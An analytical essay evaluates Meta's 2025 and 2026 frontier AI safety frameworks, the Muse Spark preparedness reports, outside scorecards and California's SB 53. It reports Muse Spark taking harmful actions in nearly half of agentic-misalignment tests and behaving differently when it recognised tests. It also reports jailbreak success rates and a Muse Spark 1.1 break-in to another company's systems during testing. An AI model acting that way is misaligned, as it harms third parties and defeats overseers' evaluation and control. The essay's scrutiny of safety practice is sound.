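Stelling and colleagues also noticed that Meta explicitly promises to test the robustness of its safeguards, for instance by trying to get round them, only for models it is not considering for external release. Meta does assess the residual risk of other models. But robustness tests seem more important for models whose weights Meta publishes.

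These percentages measure performance against criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not compliance with the Seoul pledge. The study calls the criteria an aspirational benchmark. Meta lost points for having no internal audit of AI risks, no board risk committee and no executive risk officer, none of which the Commitments require. It scored 50% on halting development, which tied for the highest score, and lost points there partly because it has no procedure for withdrawing a released model, which Commitment IV doesn't require.

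A high score wouldn't prove compliance either. The study measures whether a framework contains certain promises, so a company could score well with thresholds that are far too lenient, or with promises it doesn't keep. But a framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve companies would score 54%, so the low scores aren't simply the result of an impossible standard. Meta could have scored much higher by adopting its competitors' provisions.

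### Are the tests reliable enough?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a more basic objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that represents only their own views. They reviewed five frameworks, including Meta's, and concentrated on those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they consider stronger. They argue that a company should estimate the total risk of its work, including the chance that it has overlooked a dangerous capability or that its tests have missed one. None of the five frameworks provides for such an estimate.

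Collman and colleagues also object that companies treat test results as facts about a model. A test shows the least that a model can do, because someone may get more out of it later with better tools or further training. Their example is a sentence in which Meta writes about reaching a threshold, when it means that its tests suggest a model may have reached one. This is a little unfair, since Meta often refers to what it has "assessed". A better example is the framework's statement that if a model does not uniquely enable a threat scenario in testing, "we know that our model cannot be used" to bring about the catastrophe. Meta's testers can't know this just because they failed to enable the scenario with the model, especially if other people will be able to retrain it.

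Collman and colleagues believe that artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster if anyone built it with today's understanding. Their point about testing doesn't depend on that belief. Their demand for probabilities is more contentious, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and, as METR noted in March 2025, there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues reply that engineers should write down even a guess and then improve it. The Commitments allow companies to base thresholds on estimates of risk but don't require it, so Meta did not break its pledge by leaving out such estimates.

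### Why did AI Lab Watch give Meta only 5%?

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until September 2025, gave Meta 5% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference between the two assessments to their focus on explicit promises. Meta made firmer promises about risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

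AI Lab Watch assesses companies' safety practices more generally, so a well-written framework counts for much less. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Meta 0% both for sharing information about risks and incidents and for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety proves difficult. Meta also got 0% for preparing to protect its model weights and code against the most capable state hackers, a test so demanding that no company scored above 5%.

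Neither set of scores is precise. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted not feeling "great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, though still much better than any existing substitute. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that reasonable reviewers could disagree about their scores. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to show that Meta had the better framework.

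## What has Meta changed and done since?

In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A model can now reach a high or critical rating more easily, but Meta no longer labels its response to a critical rating "Stop". Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report on the risks of each frontier release, and by July it had published three, all far more detailed than the assessment it released with Llama 4. Meta hasn't explained why it changed the thresholds, and neither the new framework nor Meta's announcement of it mentions the Seoul Commitments.

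### Is the new framework stricter?

Meta became stricter about which models count as dangerous and softer in how it describes its response.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario | The model could substantially contribute to one | Stricter |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Softer label, but development still depends on safeguards |
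| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Little practical change |
| Risks covered | Hacking, fraud, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Stricter |
| Decision-makers | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer, and Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer |

A model only has to be a material factor in a threat scenario to "substantially contribute", so it can cross the threshold even if a rival's model could provide the same help. Meta also changed the baseline, so an outcome now counts as net new if nobody could bring it about without general-purpose AI. The 2025 version compared it with all existing tools. The change removes much of the risk creep that the old wording allowed. However, under the glossary, the control group in an uplift study still has access to existing AI models, so these studies can still understate the danger.

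The new test probably affected the rating of Muse Spark, the first model Meta assessed under it. Muse Spark launched on 8 April 2026 and powers the Meta AI assistant, and users have no access to its weights. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model without safeguards did about as well as an unnamed open-weight model on tasks that normally hold back chemical and biological attackers. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk, even though it would have been hard to describe it as uniquely enabling an attack when anyone could already download the other model.

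Meta's hacking scenarios are broader too. A model can now cross the threshold by helping attackers rob or ransom a company with typical security, if the help makes the attack much cheaper or faster. The break-in no longer has to be fully automated or defeat best security practice. The 2025 attacks on 17 organisations, in which a person directed an AI agent, would now be more likely to count. The harm must include large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", and Meta doesn't define "significant".

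The definition of frontier AI also covers more models. A new model qualifies if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas, or if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations. Meta therefore has to assess a model that outperforms its own earlier ones even if it trails competitors' models, which the Commitments arguably don't require. The change log says the old definition covered models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, so the narrow wording in the 2025 glossary may not have been a mistake.

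### What happened to the promise to stop?

Meta now classes a model as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. In both cases, Meta says it will continue development only after it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. This is still a conditional halt, but it is stricter in one respect, because in 2025 Meta could resume work on a critical model once its rating had dropped to high.

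The framework's summary table is vaguer. It allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't define "acceptable". Under the new label, continued development is also the normal course. Meta's text can still be read as consistent with commitment IV, but Meta no longer says plainly that it might have to give up on a model.

The line between high and critical risk is also unclear. For chemical and biological weapons, critical risk includes harm that could follow if someone stole the weights before release. But a thief could strip the safeguards from almost any high-risk model, so on a literal reading many high-risk models would count as critical. Meta doesn't say how likely a theft has to be. It also kept the "commercially practicable" limit on security for critical models.

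For high-risk models the change is mostly one of labels, since Meta still won't deploy one until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

Meta has not yet had to act on the promise to halt. Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, said in September 2026 that "we have not yet had to pause", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). That month, however, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without its most intensive reasoning mode, which it held back until it had finished additional safety testing, as Meta described in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

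### How would the hacking example turn out now?

The model in the earlier example solves most simple hacking exercises but can't complete an attack on a practice network. In 2025 its rating depended on whether a panel considered two extra stages of an attack significant. Meta now starts by giving the model ten tries at each of a set of simple challenges with a single target and few defences, in categories such as cryptography and web security. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it until it has completed harder tests.

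If the model solves 80% of the web challenges and 60% of the others, it gets the provisional high rating and moves on to realistic attacks on corporate networks. Meta's example of a high result there is one complete attack in ten tries without triggering an alert. If the model never reaches the data it is meant to steal, it would probably drop back to moderate, and whether it finished seven stages or nine would no longer affect its rating.

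But Meta plans to publish this model's weights, so it must also train and test a version for hacking. If that version completes an attack, the model is high-risk, and Meta would need safeguards that still work after outsiders retrain it.

Muse Spark went through much the same process. Within ten tries, it solved 79.0% of Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and 86.4% of a second set of 198. It solved 19 of 27 isolated tasks designed by the security company Irregular, but failed all ten of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. Meta rated its hacking risk moderate. Outsiders can see how Meta got from these scores to the rating, which they could not do under the 2025 framework.

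Meta said it could not rule out high risk from the next version before safeguards, so it adopted that rating as a precaution. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, the model solved 97.0% of Cybench within ten tries but completed only 0.5% of its attempts at multi-stage attacks. It also wrote working exploits for 5 of 869 known flaws in a two-hour test. The precautionary rating seems right, since under Meta's own examples a single success can be enough.

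### How does Meta measure loss of control?

Meta added loss of control because AI could cause a catastrophe without a human attacker. It defines this as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. Meta looks for failures in its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards, rather than listing possible disasters. Evaluation could fail if AI speeds up research until testing can't keep pace, or if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Monitoring could fail if a model disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

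Meta first gives a model fairly simple tests, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or pursuing a hidden side task alongside its main one. If the model passes any of them, Meta tests whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer or consistently deceive a monitoring system. Meta measures both what a model can do and what it tends to do. As an illustration, it says a model that has reached the first checkpoint should take harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on a test called Agentic Misalignment.

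That limit is very generous. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. Meta published the limit on the day it launched Muse Spark, so it probably knew the score when it chose the limit. Meta noted that the test involves an autonomous agent, and Muse Spark was not deployed as one at first. It rated the loss-of-control risk moderate mainly because the model lacked the necessary skills. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1% in July, so Meta could now make the limit much lower and that model would still pass.

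Muse Spark also showed the highest rate of test awareness that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had seen in any model. Meta followed up and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta conceded that tests of this kind can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

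### Who decides, and what will the public see?

The Chief AI Officer oversees the process and approves deployments. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments, publishes the reports and updates the framework. This answers one of the main complaints about the 2025 version, and SaferAI's low score for governance predates this change. But Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads the lab that builds the models, so the person with the final say on risk has a strong interest in releasing them. Employees can report breaches confidentially, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports will go to an internal governance team and to the two executives, whose decisions the reports may be about.

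The preparedness reports provide much of what was missing under commitment VII. Meta promises to publish each model's risk rating, the test results behind it, the evidence that safeguards work and the reasons for deployment. It may remove trade secrets, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It also promises to update a report promptly if something materially changes the assessment, and gives a "major incident" as an example.

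Meta also promised to publish a model spec describing how it wants its models to behave, along with test results showing how well they follow it. It set no deadline and doesn't appear to have published the spec. Readers can see many of the scores for Muse Spark but can't check them against the full set of rules, because Meta used an internal behaviour specification.

### Did Meta explain the changes?

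Meta was open about what it changed but said little about why, although both are part of the Seoul pledge. In the new framework, Meta promises to record a justification for each update in the change log. The log lists the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" but contains no reason for it or for dropping "uniquely enable" as the main test.

Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), doesn't give the missing reasons. It calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and explains in general terms that more advanced models need more protection. That could justify adding loss of control and lowering the trigger, but not removing the word "Stop", which the post doesn't mention. Meta therefore only partly met the Seoul requirement, and it broke its promise about the change log in the same document that contains the promise.

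### What did Meta publish with Llama 4?

Llama 4 was the first test of the 2025 framework. Meta published the weights of two models on 5 April 2025, with a model card that included a short section on critical risks. It described tests of whether the models could help with chemical and biological weapons, but didn't give the results. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It did not assign a risk level under the framework or discuss how the models might behave if outsiders removed their safeguards.

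When Meta later tested Muse Spark on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems, it also tested Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two released Llama 4 models. Maverick scored 26.1% and Muse Spark 49.7%. Expert virologists averaged about 22%, according to the test's developers. A good score doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon, but Meta would now have to explain such a result.

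### What did Meta find in Muse Spark?

Muse Spark was high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and moderate or lower afterwards. Meta worked with the AI company Faculty on tasks representing difficult steps in an attack, and experts wrote a marking scheme for each. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points. Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. Meta described these results as a lower bound because Muse Spark had no internet access or other tools.

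Meta then added refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse. The Meta AI assistant refused 98.0% of dangerous requests on the BioTIER biosecurity test, above the 80% that Meta requires. It still refused between 92.6% and 99.2% when testers used standard tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta requires only 40% under such attacks, so a model could answer up to 60% of the dangerous requests and still meet the requirement.

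These tricks were fixed templates applied the same way to every request. A determined attacker changes tactics after each refusal, and Meta said it still planned to investigate such attacks for chemical and biological risks. On a general test of prohibited requests, attackers who adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. That figure is for the model alone, without Meta AI's extra protections, so it doesn't refute the moderate rating. But it suggests the fixed templates were too easy a test.

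Meta also did not fully assess the risk of new biological weapons. It thought Muse Spark might pose similar dangers there, but considered that outcome less relevant to a chat assistant. Nor did it test the effects of malicious retraining, because users had no access to the model's weights. The moderate rating therefore does not indicate whether Muse Spark would be safe to publish openly.

Meta presented the report in its announcement of 8 April, but the report is dated 28 April, so Meta either published it after the launch or revised it. The framework calls only for a report "in a timely manner".

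Meta also reported on two later versions. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in June 2026, gave the same ratings to a version that uses several agents to reason for longer. Meta did not repeat the full hacking tests because users could reach this version only through a chat window that lacked the necessary tools. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July and was open to outside developers, who could give it such tools. Meta rated its risk as high for hacking as well as for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and as moderate or lower after them.

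### What happened when a model broke into another company?

On 5 August 2026, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test (CNN story in ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta said the model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service, and compared the case with earlier ones at other companies (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). People familiar with the matter identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems (Chinese news outlet 界面, *Meta旗下AI模型据悉在网络安全测试期间黑入一家公司*, 2026).

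Meta blamed its evaluation partner for mistakenly giving the model internet access, as Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, so the model did not have to escape to get online. That makes the incident less alarming as evidence of a model resisting control, but more alarming as evidence about Meta's precautions. The new framework lists the ability to contain AI among the areas that need more research before Meta can measure them properly, so Meta had no threshold for this kind of failure.

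The break-in is the sort of real-world evidence that a preparedness report should take into account, but it doesn't prove that the July rating was wrong. Breaking into one online service can be much easier than completing an attack on a well-defended corporate network, and Meta had already rated the model high for hacking before safeguards. Meta said it was investigating and would publish a full account once it had the facts. It isn't clear whether Meta has published that account or updated the July report. Under its own framework, Meta must update the report if it considers the break-in a major incident.

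### Have outside ratings improved?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Meta a D in December 2025, scoring it 1.10 out of 4.3 and ranking it sixth of eight companies. The index found a wide gap between the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the other five. It attributed the gap largely to limited disclosure and weak evidence of systematic safety processes. The preparedness reports address both. Meta had risen to fourth by the summer 2026 edition, but its rank also depends on how competitors perform, so the rise is only rough evidence of how much Meta improved.

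### Which promises can anyone enforce?

California has turned part of the voluntary system into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that now appears in Meta's definition. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of new frontier models when they deploy them, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

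Meta's failure to explain the new thresholds could therefore be a legal problem as well as a broken promise, although a court might accept the general remarks in its announcement. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk, and a $1 million fine would have little effect on a company of Meta's size. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the August break-in probably didn't qualify.

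In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that is more detailed than the Seoul commitments. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. According to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Act's open-source exemption doesn't extend to the most powerful models, so publishing their weights wouldn't release Meta from the duties that apply to them. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it planned to publish the weights.
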